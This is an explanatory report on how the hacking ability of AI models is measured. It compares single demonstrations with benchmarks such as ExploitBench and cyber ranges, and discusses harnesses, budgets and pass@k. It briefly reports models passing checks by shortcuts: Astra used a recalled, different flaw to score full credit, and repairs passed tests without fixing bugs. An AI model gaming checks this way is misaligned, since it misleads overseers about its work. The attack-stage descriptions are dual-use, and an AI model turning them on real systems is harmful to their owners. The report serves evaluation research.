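# Measuring how well AI can hack: single demonstrations and benchmark scores

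## What counts as hacking ability, and two ways to test it

Hacking means getting a computer system to do something its owner forbids, such as handing over private data or running a stranger's program. Criminals and intelligence services do it, and so do security firms hired to find weak spots before attackers do. AI models can now do a good deal of it too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began tracking their hacking ability in 2023. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. The new model, made by Anthropic, carried out attacks that would take professionals days.

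Claims about how well AI can hack rest mainly on demonstrations and benchmarks. In a demonstration, an AI system makes one or a few attempts at a hacking task, and the testers mainly describe what it did. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets testers compare scores across many models.

Either way, the tester has to decide what counts as hacking. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) defines a model as cyber-capable if, once connected to tools, it can perform tasks from professional attack work, such as finding flaws, exploiting them and moving from machine to machine. The definition doesn't depend on what anyone intends to do with the model. It also covers models that do some of these tasks well and others badly, which is usually the case.

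### The steps of an attack

An attacker typically starts by looking for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that someone could misuse. A vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about is called a zero-day. To get in, the attacker needs an exploit, which is code or input that uses the vulnerability to make the system do what its owner forbids. A working exploit often gives control of only one machine, which is rarely the one the attacker wants. The attacker then moves through the network, collecting passwords and wider permissions, until they reach their goal, such as a customer database or an administrator's account.

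*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an example attack. A program exploring a company's public website finds a hidden debugging page that runs any command a visitor sends it, which gives the attacker a way into the server. The attacker then takes full control of that server, gets past its defensive software, moves to internal machines including a database server, and finally takes control of the whole cluster.

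Many real attackers get in without using an exploit. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Two of the four were phishing (tricking someone into giving access) and the misuse of valid accounts. A test that begins with a software flaw doesn't cover either of these.

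Security professionals break attacks down in more detail than this. The Cyberattack Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages, and MITRE ATT&CK is a large catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared existing AI tests with classifications like these. They found that testers paid much attention to exploiting vulnerabilities and little to scouting a target, avoiding detection or keeping access once inside. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes a similar criticism of benchmarks.

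A model that is good at one step may be poor at the next. Eugene Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* gives an example from ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Most of the eight publicly available models could trigger the flaws, but none could then run code of its own choosing. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, did so with 18 of the 41.

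The later steps of an attack aren't always harder, either. Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems separately on breaking into web applications and on spreading through a network from a first foothold. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 16.1% of the break-in tasks and 31.7% of the spreading tasks. These rates can't be compared directly because the tasks differ. But when the researchers gave more concrete hints, the break-in rate doubled to 33.0%, so much of the difficulty of breaking in was probably finding where to attack.

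The newest models are still uneven. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing company Irregular gave the OpenAI model short tasks in three areas. The model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% on evasion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94%, 85% and 51%, so exploitation improved by 15 points and evasion by only one.

Small differences in a model's reliability at each step have a large effect on its chance of completing a long attack. Taking over The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks, requires 32 steps. A model with a 95% chance of success at each step and no retries would complete all 32 about 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). At 99% per step, it would do so about 72% of the time. In real attempts a model can usually retry a failed step, which improves its chances, but the effect of small differences is still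 large.

A chain can also leave some skills untested. AISI built another network, Cooling Tower, around the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview at first failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at the industrial part. A newer version of the model finished the network in 3 of 10 attempts.

### What goes into a test

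A language model on its own reads and writes text. To break into a computer system, it needs a harness, which is software that lets it run commands, use tools and keep track of its work. Many researchers call this a "scaffold" or "scaffolding". A model in a harness is called an agent.

One of the simplest harnesses comes from *end to end hacking with language models* (2024), Chauvin's write-up of a project from summer 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote out its thinking and then a command. The harness ran the command on a computer with hacking tools installed, sent back the output, and repeated the cycle. Even this was hard to get right, and at that stage faults in the harness caused more failures than faults in the model.

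The harness can greatly change a model's result. Yan describes a test on 40 simulated networks in which Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, reached valuable data in 3 networks with the best earlier harness and in 37 with a new one called Incalmo. Incalmo let the model plan in broad steps, such as scanning or moving to another machine, and left the exact commands to specialised helper agents. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, even when only the model appears in the headline.

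Results also depend on the token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. Tokens are words or pieces of words. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of short tests, and up to 100 million on its simulated networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the smaller budget understates what recent models can do. AISI keeps that budget so that it can compare new models with old ones.

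Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, including their choice of prompts, tools, harness and budget. It matters because, on a philosophical account that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites, a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model that refuses a hacking task because of its safety training has not tried in this sense, so testers often switch the safeguards off. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions outside groups that reportedly used better harnesses to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release testing had found.

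Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, a format that began as an exercise for human hackers. The designer hides a string of characters, the flag, where only someone who has broken in should be able to read it, and the agent proves success by handing it over. The designer can adjust the difficulty by giving the agent only the program, adding a description of the flaw, or even including the developer's fix. The flag is good but imperfect proof, because an agent may reach it by a route the designer never meant to test. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, used two other models to check the records of attempts for such shortcuts.

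A CTF task usually tests one or a few skills in isolation. To test a whole attack, researchers use a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines that an agent can attack safely. In one range, The Last Ones, the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the steps involved, including scouting, exploitation, stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the range. In AISI's ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network, and AISI noted in July 2026 that the ranges still had no active defenders.

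There are also question-and-answer tests, which measure what a model knows about topics such as malware or network protocols. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) distinguishes these from tests of whether a model can carry out an attack.

### Demonstrations and benchmarks compared

Demonstrations and benchmarks can use the same model, the same harness and even the same target. Four features separate them.

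| Feature | Demonstration | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | One or a few | Many, across all the tasks and for every model |
| Choice of tasks | The tester picks a target, sometimes because it looks solvable | The designers fix the set, and every model faces the same one |
| Judging success | A person usually examines what happened | A fixed rule decides, usually applied by a program |
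| What testers report | An account of what the system did | A score, such as the share of tasks solved |

Chauvin's project is a good example of testing by demonstration, partly because the write-up is so frank. It centres on an annotated video of GPT-4 taking over an old Windows machine with a famous exploit. Chauvin picked seven practice machines from about 300 because they were rated easy, and GPT-4 broke into two of them at least once. Chauvin admitted to some cherry-picking and gave no success rates. But the write-up explains what the model did and why its failed attempts failed, which readers couldn't learn from a percentage.

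Evidence of hacking ability can be small or large, and either kind can be qualitative or quantitative. "Demonstration" therefore doesn't simply mean small and descriptive evidence, nor "benchmark" large and numerical evidence. Chauvin's video is small and qualitative. AISI's April test of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones was also small, with ten attempts on one network, but AISI reported it in numbers: the model finished the attack 3 times and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. CyberGym is large and quantitative, with 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a known flaw.

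Evidence that is both large-scale and qualitative is rarer. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks, and sorted examples by stage of attack. Attackers asked for help with researching a target's systems, for example, or writing more persuasive fraudulent emails. The list shows what people wanted from the models, which no score could show, but it gives no success rate, and nobody set the attackers a task.

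The Last Ones fits partly in each column of the table. Like a benchmark, it has a fixed scoring rule and AISI has run it on many models, but it is a single task with few attempts per model. Irregular's report on GPT-6 Astra contains both kinds of evidence: a score of 86 out of 226 on challenges against real software and hardware, and short descriptions of individual flaws that the model found during testing.

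Readers tend to dismiss whichever kind of evidence they like less. In *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, written in late 2025, Irregular observed that people call strong test scores artificial and impressive performance in real incidents anecdotal. Each complaint has some merit, but how much depends on what one wants to find out.

### Which test suits which question

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) lists open questions, including how AI will change each step of an attack and its cost, and which attackers it will help. For someone testing a model, these reduce to five questions: whether an attack can be done at all, how often, at what cost, against which targets, and by whom.

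One genuine demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something. GPT-6 Astra found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that ran code on the server, and a benchmark score would not make it more certain that the model can do this. Failures are much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will still fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

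Measuring how often a model succeeds takes a benchmark, or at least many repeated attempts. Results can be reported as the average success rate or as the number of tasks the model solves at least once, and the two can differ a lot. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% but succeeded at least once on nine of the ten. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but the average is a better guide if the first mistake would expose the attacker.

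Measuring cost requires tests that record money, time and tokens, preferably next to what people would need for the same work. Rodriguez and colleagues think the main danger is that AI could make it cheaper to carry out the stages of an attack that used to take scarce expertise. They propose tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track consumer prices. A single demonstration can understate the cost of an attack because it may leave out failed attempts. Chauvin's recorded session cost $2.40, but if two attempts in three failed at the same price, each success would cost $7.20 on average. Some benchmarks measure the length of a task by how long skilled people need to complete it. They then report a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

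A demonstration on real software is good evidence about that software. A cyber range is better for whole networks, provided its defences resemble those of the organisations of concern. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on networks that did not respond. When the researchers added an AI defender, it kept the attacker out of all 15 machines in one scenario and cut the number of captured machines by 45% in another. A success rate from an undefended range should probably not be applied to a defended company at all.

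The hardest question is who could carry out an attack with AI. A test of an agent working alone does not show how much the same model would help a novice, or how much faster it would make an expert. Researchers call that help uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human performance due to AI access. The natural way to measure uplift is a trial that randomly assigns who gets the AI. Reports of real attacks are a weaker substitute because, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out, they rarely let anyone say with confidence that AI, rather than some unrelated factor, made the difference.

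By December 2026, AI could clearly hack. Many older benchmarks had become too easy to tell the best models apart, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. It was still unknown how they would fare against a real organisation with a good security team. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

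## Single demonstrations, on practice targets and on real software

If an AI system really breaks into a machine in a demonstration, that one success proves it can break into that machine, even if nobody repeats it. The success also sets a lower bound on the system's ability, since the system might do more with a better harness or a larger token budget.

A single demonstration shows what a model can do only under the conditions of the test: the exact software, the tools and information the model had, and whatever people did along the way. If an expert pointed the model to the faulty part of the code, the success is partly the expert's. The tester also has to check how the model succeeded. A model that finds a ready-made exploit online and runs it has broken in, but it hasn't shown that it can write one.

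Failures prove much less, because the model may have run out of budget or started down a bad path. Even ten independent failures in a row only show, with 95% confidence, that its success rate is below about 26%.

### What selection does to a success

Suppose a system succeeds at 5% of tasks, and a tester tries it on 30. The chance that all 30 attempts fail is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the tester has about a 79% chance of getting at least one success. If the tester publishes only a video of that success, viewers can't tell the system from one that succeeds 95% of the time.

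How strongly the video supports a claim of reliability therefore depends on the number of attempts. If the tester made a single attempt, a success is 19 times as likely from the 95% system as from the 5% system, which is strong evidence that the system is reliable. If the tester made 30 attempts and showed the best one, the ratio falls to about 1.3. The video still proves that the system can do the task, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the system succeeds.

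The arithmetic is the same if 30 separate teams each try one task and only the successful ones write it up, so this can happen without any team being dishonest.

### Practice targets and known flaws

Chauvin's GPT-4 project, carried out in 2023 and published in 2024, is now dated, but few testers have been as open about selection. Chauvin tested GPT-4 on seven easy machines from Hack The Box, a website with deliberately vulnerable machines for people to practise on. GPT-4 broke into two and seemed about to get into a third when Chauvin stopped the run by mistake. GPT-4 chose the commands, and Chauvin approved each one before it ran as a safety measure. People had published solutions to these machines, and GPT-4 had probably seen some of them in training. Chauvin could not give a success rate, only a guess of one success in a handful of tries once the harness was good enough.

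The write-up is most useful on the failures, which Chauvin sorted by cause. The model caused some of them. GPT-4 would identify the right vulnerability, try the wrong way of exploiting it, and dismiss it as a dead end. The harness caused more, for example when a session exceeded the roughly 8,000 tokens the model could process at once. Sometimes both contributed. In one attempt, GPT-4 had taken over the machine and was looking for the flag when a command to list a folder caused an error in the harness. GPT-4 tried variations of the command until it ran out of tokens, though a slightly different one would have worked.

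So GPT-4's failure to solve five of the machines largely reflected the limits of what one person had programmed in a few weeks. Chauvin thought it would be a mistake to focus on the low reliability. Chauvin's forecast of effective hacking agents by 2026 at the latest has held up well.

Other researchers soon moved from practice machines to flaws in real programs. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 vulnerabilities that were public but that some users might not yet have patched. They chose only flaws they could reproduce in open-source software, and rebuilt the vulnerable programs in a closed test environment. Their harness was 91 lines of code and gave the model a terminal, a web browser and web search. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given their public descriptions, but only one (7%) without them.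 Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

The 87% is the share of flaws that GPT-4 exploited in at least one of five attempts. On average, 40% of attempts succeeded. At $3.52 per attempt, Fang and colleagues put the cost of each success at $8.80. They concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Without the descriptions, it identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but could exploit only one of the flaws it identified.

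Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, interpreted the same results very differently. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most a few lines long and all linked from the official US vulnerability database. The agent could search the web, so it had probably fetched and adapted these exploits. Fang and colleagues had pointed out that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, which rules out most memorisation but not looking up the exploits online. They had withheld the prompt, the code and the model's output, so nobody outside the team could check whether the agent had done this.

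Rohlf's objection doesn't change the finding that an agent with internet access could exploit known flaws in real programs, and real attackers have internet access too. But it badly weakens the claim that GPT-4 could work out an exploit from a description. The drop from 87% to 7% without the description doesn't show whether GPT-4 worked out the exploits or looked them up, since an agent that doesn't know which flaw it is looking for can't look up the exploit either.

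The obvious test was to run the same agent with web search turned off. Rohlf tried something close to this by giving GPT-4 only the description of one flaw. GPT-4 failed because it needed a detail that was in the public exploits but not in the description. Rohlf's test covered only one flaw, so it doesn't settle much.

Models have since become far better at this kind of work. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built working exploits from eight of them on its own.

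### Unknown flaws in real software

Rohlf's worry mostly doesn't apply to zero-days, because nobody has published an exploit to copy. The early systems found new flaws but did not exploit them.

In August 2024, automated systems in the semifinal of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 22 flaws that the organisers had planted. They also found one real bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine (DARPA, 2024). That bug gave a team at Google the idea of looking for a more serious one there.

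The team's agent, Big Sleep, ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model. People chose the target, SQLite, and the starting points. They collected recent changes to its code, removed the trivial ones, and asked the agent to look for related mistakes that might remain. Google Project Zero (2024), which hunts for zero-days, explained that this task suits a language model better than an open-ended search because one mistake often has a similar one nearby.

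Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite and produced an input that crashed the program. The team then worked out that an attacker could probably exploit the error. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they heard about it, before the error reached an official release. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software.

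Google Project Zero published excerpts from one successful run. It didn't say how many runs there were, or how many code changes the agent had examined without finding anything, so no one can calculate a success rate. It also compared the agent with fuzzing, the standard automated method, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing had not found the bug after 150 hours of processor time.

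That comparison makes the agent look slightly better than it should. The fuzzing set-ups normally used on SQLite either left out the faulty component or contained an older version without the bug, so the bug may have gone unnoticed partly because few people had tested that code. The team thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably do at least as well as its agent.

The following year, one researcher reported a discovery with much better numbers. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan describes checking a part of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that shares files over a network. Heelan had already found a flaw there by hand and used it to test o3, a new model from OpenAI. Heelan chose about 3,300 lines of code containing the flaw, explained what the code was for, and told o3 which type of memory error to look for.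 Heelan then sent the same request 100 times, without a harness. o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66, and raised false alarms in the rest.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code. It found the known flaw in only 1 run out of 100, but among the other reports Heelan noticed one describing a similar flaw that was new, which was the zero-day. Heelan estimated that there were about 50 bad reports for every good one, so the discovery also needed someone who could recognise a good one. From the new report, Heelan also realised that the fix proposed for the first flaw was inadequate.

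Heelan counted the failures, so we can see how much luck matters when successes are this rare. At a rate of 1 success in 100, someone who ran o3 ten times on the larger body of code would have had about a 90% chance of missing the known flaw every time, and might well have concluded that o3 couldn't find it.

Heelan also tried two older Anthropic models on the smaller body of code. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Heelan took this as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but the gap between 8 and 3 could easily be chance, while chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between 8 and 0.

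Within about a year, searching for vulnerabilities took far less human preparation. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes how a researcher at Anthropic downloaded the code for one program after another and ran a trivial script on each. Anthropic's team used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities.

Heelan came across a zero-day by accident while testing a model. *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, from the testing company Irregular, reports that the company's test suite accidentally turned up three zero-days in two real programs while the company was making the tests more realistic. Accidental finds like these are somewhat better evidence than finds on a hand-picked target, since nobody chose the program because it looked easy to break.

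### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, the DARPA contest that had turned up the SQLite bug, held its final in August 2025. Teams had two years to build systems that find and repair flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the seven finalists' systems then worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

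The organisers chose real open-source programs as targets and planted flaws in them. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that those flaws could not have appeared in any model's training data. Finding a flaw meant producing an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing. The contest didn't require working exploits.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and repaired 43. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* gives a detection rate of 77% because DARPA had originally announced 70 planted flaws. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, though Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

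Much of this didn't require AI. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing in laboratory conditions, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The contestants' systems found 22 that fuzzing had missed, and those are a better guide to what language models added. In 15 of those 22 cases, the system was checking a recent change to the code, which narrowed down where to look.

The teams also relied on AI to very different degrees. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the winner, Team Atlanta, mostly used traditional methods alongside OpenAI's models. Theori, which came third, said its system would still work using only its AI parts.

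The failures are unusually well documented, because the organisers kept a database of results and the teams agreed to release their code. Even so, Zhang and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a system had missed a flaw because it lacked the ability or because something had broken. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and the runner-up 219.4, and most of the differences between teams were due to whose systems kept running. One target took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably disabled the systems in second and third place, so their missing results are very little evidence of AI's ability.

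### GPT-6 Astra against hardened software

OpenAI set GPT-6 Astra a much harder task before releasing it in September 2026. The model had to find unknown flaws in a browser and an operating-system kernel, and then turn them into working attacks. Both were widely used and hardened, meaning they had extra defences to make flaws difficult to exploit.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company chose the targets and gave Astra their source code, common debugging tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and check the results but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

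After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then discovered that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that opening a single file in the browser was enough to let the attacker run commands on the computer. Astra took no more than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the operating system.

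This demonstration is about as good as one can be at showing that a capability exists, because the flaws were new, the experts didn't share their ideas, and they caught the problem with the first target. OpenAI used the tests to help justify rating the model's hacking ability Critical.

The tests are much weaker evidence of how often Astra would succeed. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts, the cost, or an older model's results on the same targets. It mentions "several" evaluations, on software "including" the browser and the kernel, so Astra may have failed to break other targets. OpenAI also withheld the products' names and the details of the attacks, because some users may not have patched yet.

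Irregular also tested Astra and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because Irregular used different targets and cut off the public internet. "Hardened" also has no fixed meaning, so the two sets of targets may not have been equally difficult. But Irregular's result is a good reason not to assume that Astra could break any hardened program in 41 hours.

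### What transcripts add to a score

A transcript records what a model wrote, which commands it ran and what came back, so it can show that the model succeeded in a way the tester didn't mean to measure. Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known browser flaws. In one task it received the description and patch for a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used that to break in. This counted as a full success. OpenAI, which reported the case, warned that familiarity with old flaws may have inflated the result.

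Someone who read only Big Sleep's clear final report would credit the agent with more foresight than it had. According to the transcript, the agent began with a vague suspicion about how SQLite handled certain queries. Its first test failed because it relied on a component that wasn't installed, so the agent looked for a substitute and tried again. The program then crashed because of a slightly different bug from the one the agent had in mind, and only afterwards did the agent explain the cause precisely. The transcript is also good evidence that the agent could recover from a setback, which a report of its success alone would not show.

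Transcripts also help show which parts of an attack are difficult. In one successful attack, Fang and colleagues' agent spent 70 of the 100 steps navigating a website. A model better at using websites could have used fewer steps without knowing more about hacking.

Automatic tests can pass faulty work, so sometimes people need to read the work itself. Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents write repairs for the contest's planted flaws. One was Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and the other was a minimal agent built only for repairing flaws. Experts examined the repairs that passed every automatic test and judged 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the minimal agent's to be wrong. Some of the wrong repairs stopped the crash without fixing the underlying mistake.

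Published transcripts also have a selection problem. Google Project Zero published annotated highlights from a successful run. Complete transcripts of a few failed runs would have helped readers judge how typical that run was.

### What a demonstration should report

To judge a demonstration, readers mainly need the number of attempts, the budget, the amount of human help and a point of comparison. The number of attempts should include those on targets the testers dropped, since leaving them out has the same effect as leaving out failed runs. The budget should cover the failures as well as the success.

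Human help includes choosing where to look and picking the good report out of the bad ones, even if nobody intervened during the attack. Without a comparison to an older model or a conventional tool, it's hard to know whether the new model made the difference or the target was easy.

The demonstrations above vary a lot on these points:

| Demonstration | Attempts | Budget | Human help | Comparison |
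|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin, GPT-4 | Rough guess only | $2.40 for the recorded session | Picked easy machines; approved each command | Fastest human solved the recorded machine in 2 minutes |
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 | 5 per flaw | $3.52 per attempt | Supplied descriptions of the flaws | Nine other models and two conventional scanners |
| Big Sleep | Not given | Not given | Selected code changes to start from | 150 processor-hours of fuzzing |
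| Heelan, o3 | 100 per set-up | About 27,000 or 100,000 tokens of input per run | Chose the code and type of flaw; read the reports | Two older models, on the known flaw only |
| AI Cyber Challenge final | One scored run per team | Up to $135,000 per team | None during the run | Fuzzing alone, tested afterwards |
| GPT-6 Astra, hands-on tests | Not given | Hours only | Supervision, and a request to adapt the browser attack | None on the same targets |

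Readers also need to know exactly what the target was. If OpenAI's experts had not checked the browser, the company might have announced a successful attack on a version that nobody uses.

Testers sometimes have good reasons to withhold details, especially while a flaw remains unpatched. Fang and colleagues had much less reason to do so, as Rohlf argued, because exploits for most of the flaws they tested were already public. In either case, testers can report the four items without revealing their method. OpenAI could say how many products Astra attacked, and how many it failed to break, without naming any of them.

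## How a hacking benchmark turns attempts into a score

Before the first attempt, benchmark designers have to decide how many attempts a model gets, what its budget is, how much human help it receives and what to compare its results with. These choices can change the model's score a great deal.

### One task from start to finish

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, built all 41 of their tasks around past flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. One task uses CVE-2024-2887, a flaw in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code on web pages. (The code is the flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.)

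The agent works in a container, a sealed software environment. The container holds V8's source code from before the fix, working copies of the vulnerable and repaired versions, and ordinary debugging tools. Lee and Brumley specified the exact version of every component, so anyone who rebuilds the task later gets the same target.

The prompt contains the flaw's number, a short description and the exact code change that repaired it, but no example of an attack. The agent is therefore in the position of an attacker who has studied a security update and is targeting people who haven't installed it.

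The agent has six tools. One fetches the instructions, one runs commands, three handle files, and the last submits work for grading. The agent can submit any number of times, but the grading shows only which goals it has reached. It gets 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than money or time so that models wouldn't be penalised for things unrelated to hacking, since prices differ about tenfold between models and some companies' servers are slower than others.

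A program grades each submission by running it on an untouched copy of V8, so changes the agent made to its own copy don't matter. The final goal is to run code of the attacker's choosing. To test for this, the grader generates a random string that the attack must write somewhere code on a web page can't normally reach. It repeats the test three times, with a new string and a new arrangement of memory each time, and gives credit only if the attack works every time. Models often wrote a fixed memory address into their attacks, which works only if the arrangement of memory stays the same. None of the 429 submissions that did this earned credit for it.

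Mythos Preview reached the final goal in all three attempts on this flaw, at a median of 118 turns and $43. GPT-5.5 failed all three attempts with the same harness, though one reached every goal except the last. When Lee and Brumley switched to Codex, OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 165 turns for $17.80.

### Partial credit and averages

Under a pass-or-fail rule, GPT-5.5's near miss would have counted the same as an attempt that got nowhere. ExploitBench instead has a ladder of 16 rungs in five groups:

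- Two rungs are for reaching the faulty code.
- Three are for triggering the flaw, for example by crashing the vulnerable version but not the repaired one.
- Four are for controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain attacks.
- Five are for reading or changing memory outside the sandbox.
- Two are for taking control of the program and running the attacker's own code.

The bottom rungs are weak evidence of skill, because the prompt contains the fix, which shows where the flaw is. The models differed much more in whether they could escape the sandbox. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside it on 16 flaws but never got out. Mythos Preview got out on 21 and ran its own code on 18.

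Researchers then combine the attempts into one number in different ways. Lee and Brumley made three attempts per flaw and counted every rung that at least one attempt reached. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses the average over all attempts, which is lower for any model that succeeds only sometimes. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, credit Mythos Preview with full success on 21 flaws instead of 18 after adding a second set of runs, in which the harness prompted the model to keep going or to wrap up.

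OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made five attempts per flaw, gave full credit if any attempt ran the attacker's code, and otherwise counted the rungs reached across all five. Astra's score therefore means it fully exploited every flaw at least once.

Sol's score includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that Sol fully exploited 78.5% of the tasks. A model that reached the first nine rungs on every task would score 56% without escaping the sandbox. A model that finished half the tasks and stopped at the ninth rung on the rest would score 78%.

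ExploitBench has 41 tasks, according to Lee and Brumley, Epoch AI and OpenAI. Sources sometimes say 20, but those 20 tasks belong to a separate set that OpenAI built from V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The aim in that set is to run the attacker's code, and OpenAI reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. The 300-turn limit held Sol back. In a run that hit fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, still less than a third of Astra's score.

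### Repeated attempts and pass@k

If a model has a 10% chance of success per attempt, its pass@1 is 10%. Its pass@10, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Testers don't know the true chance of success, so they have to estimate pass@k from the attempts they made. If a model succeeded in c of n attempts at a task, the standard estimate is

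pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures.

Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and we want to estimate pass@2. There are C(10, 2) = 45 pairs of attempts, and C(7, 2) = 21 of them contain two failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53.

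The standard estimate averages over all pairs of attempts, each of which is a fair sample of what two attempts can achieve. This makes it unbiased, meaning that if we repeated the whole experiment many times, its average would be exactly right. A simpler calculation uses the observed success rate of 30% to get 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, but this method gives results that are too low on average.

A large k can make rare successes look routine. If a model solves a task once in 16 attempts, its estimated pass@12 on that task is 75%.

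Testers also need to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging over the benchmark, because a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks. SRE-Bench, for example, has 262 tasks in which the model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Sol solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four. Most of its failures therefore came from a large group of tasks that it could rarely or never do. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so extra attempts let it solve nearly all the tasks it had failed at first.

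A high pass@k is enough to develop a browser exploit, because the attacker can download a copy of the browser and fail in private a hundred times. Someone breaking into a company's network usually has no copy to practise on, and each failure may set off an alarm.

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and each failure has a 20% chance of alerting the defenders. An attacker who keeps trying until they either succeed or alert the defenders will succeed about 36% of the time. If every failure alerts the defenders, the chance of success is 10%, the same as pass@1.

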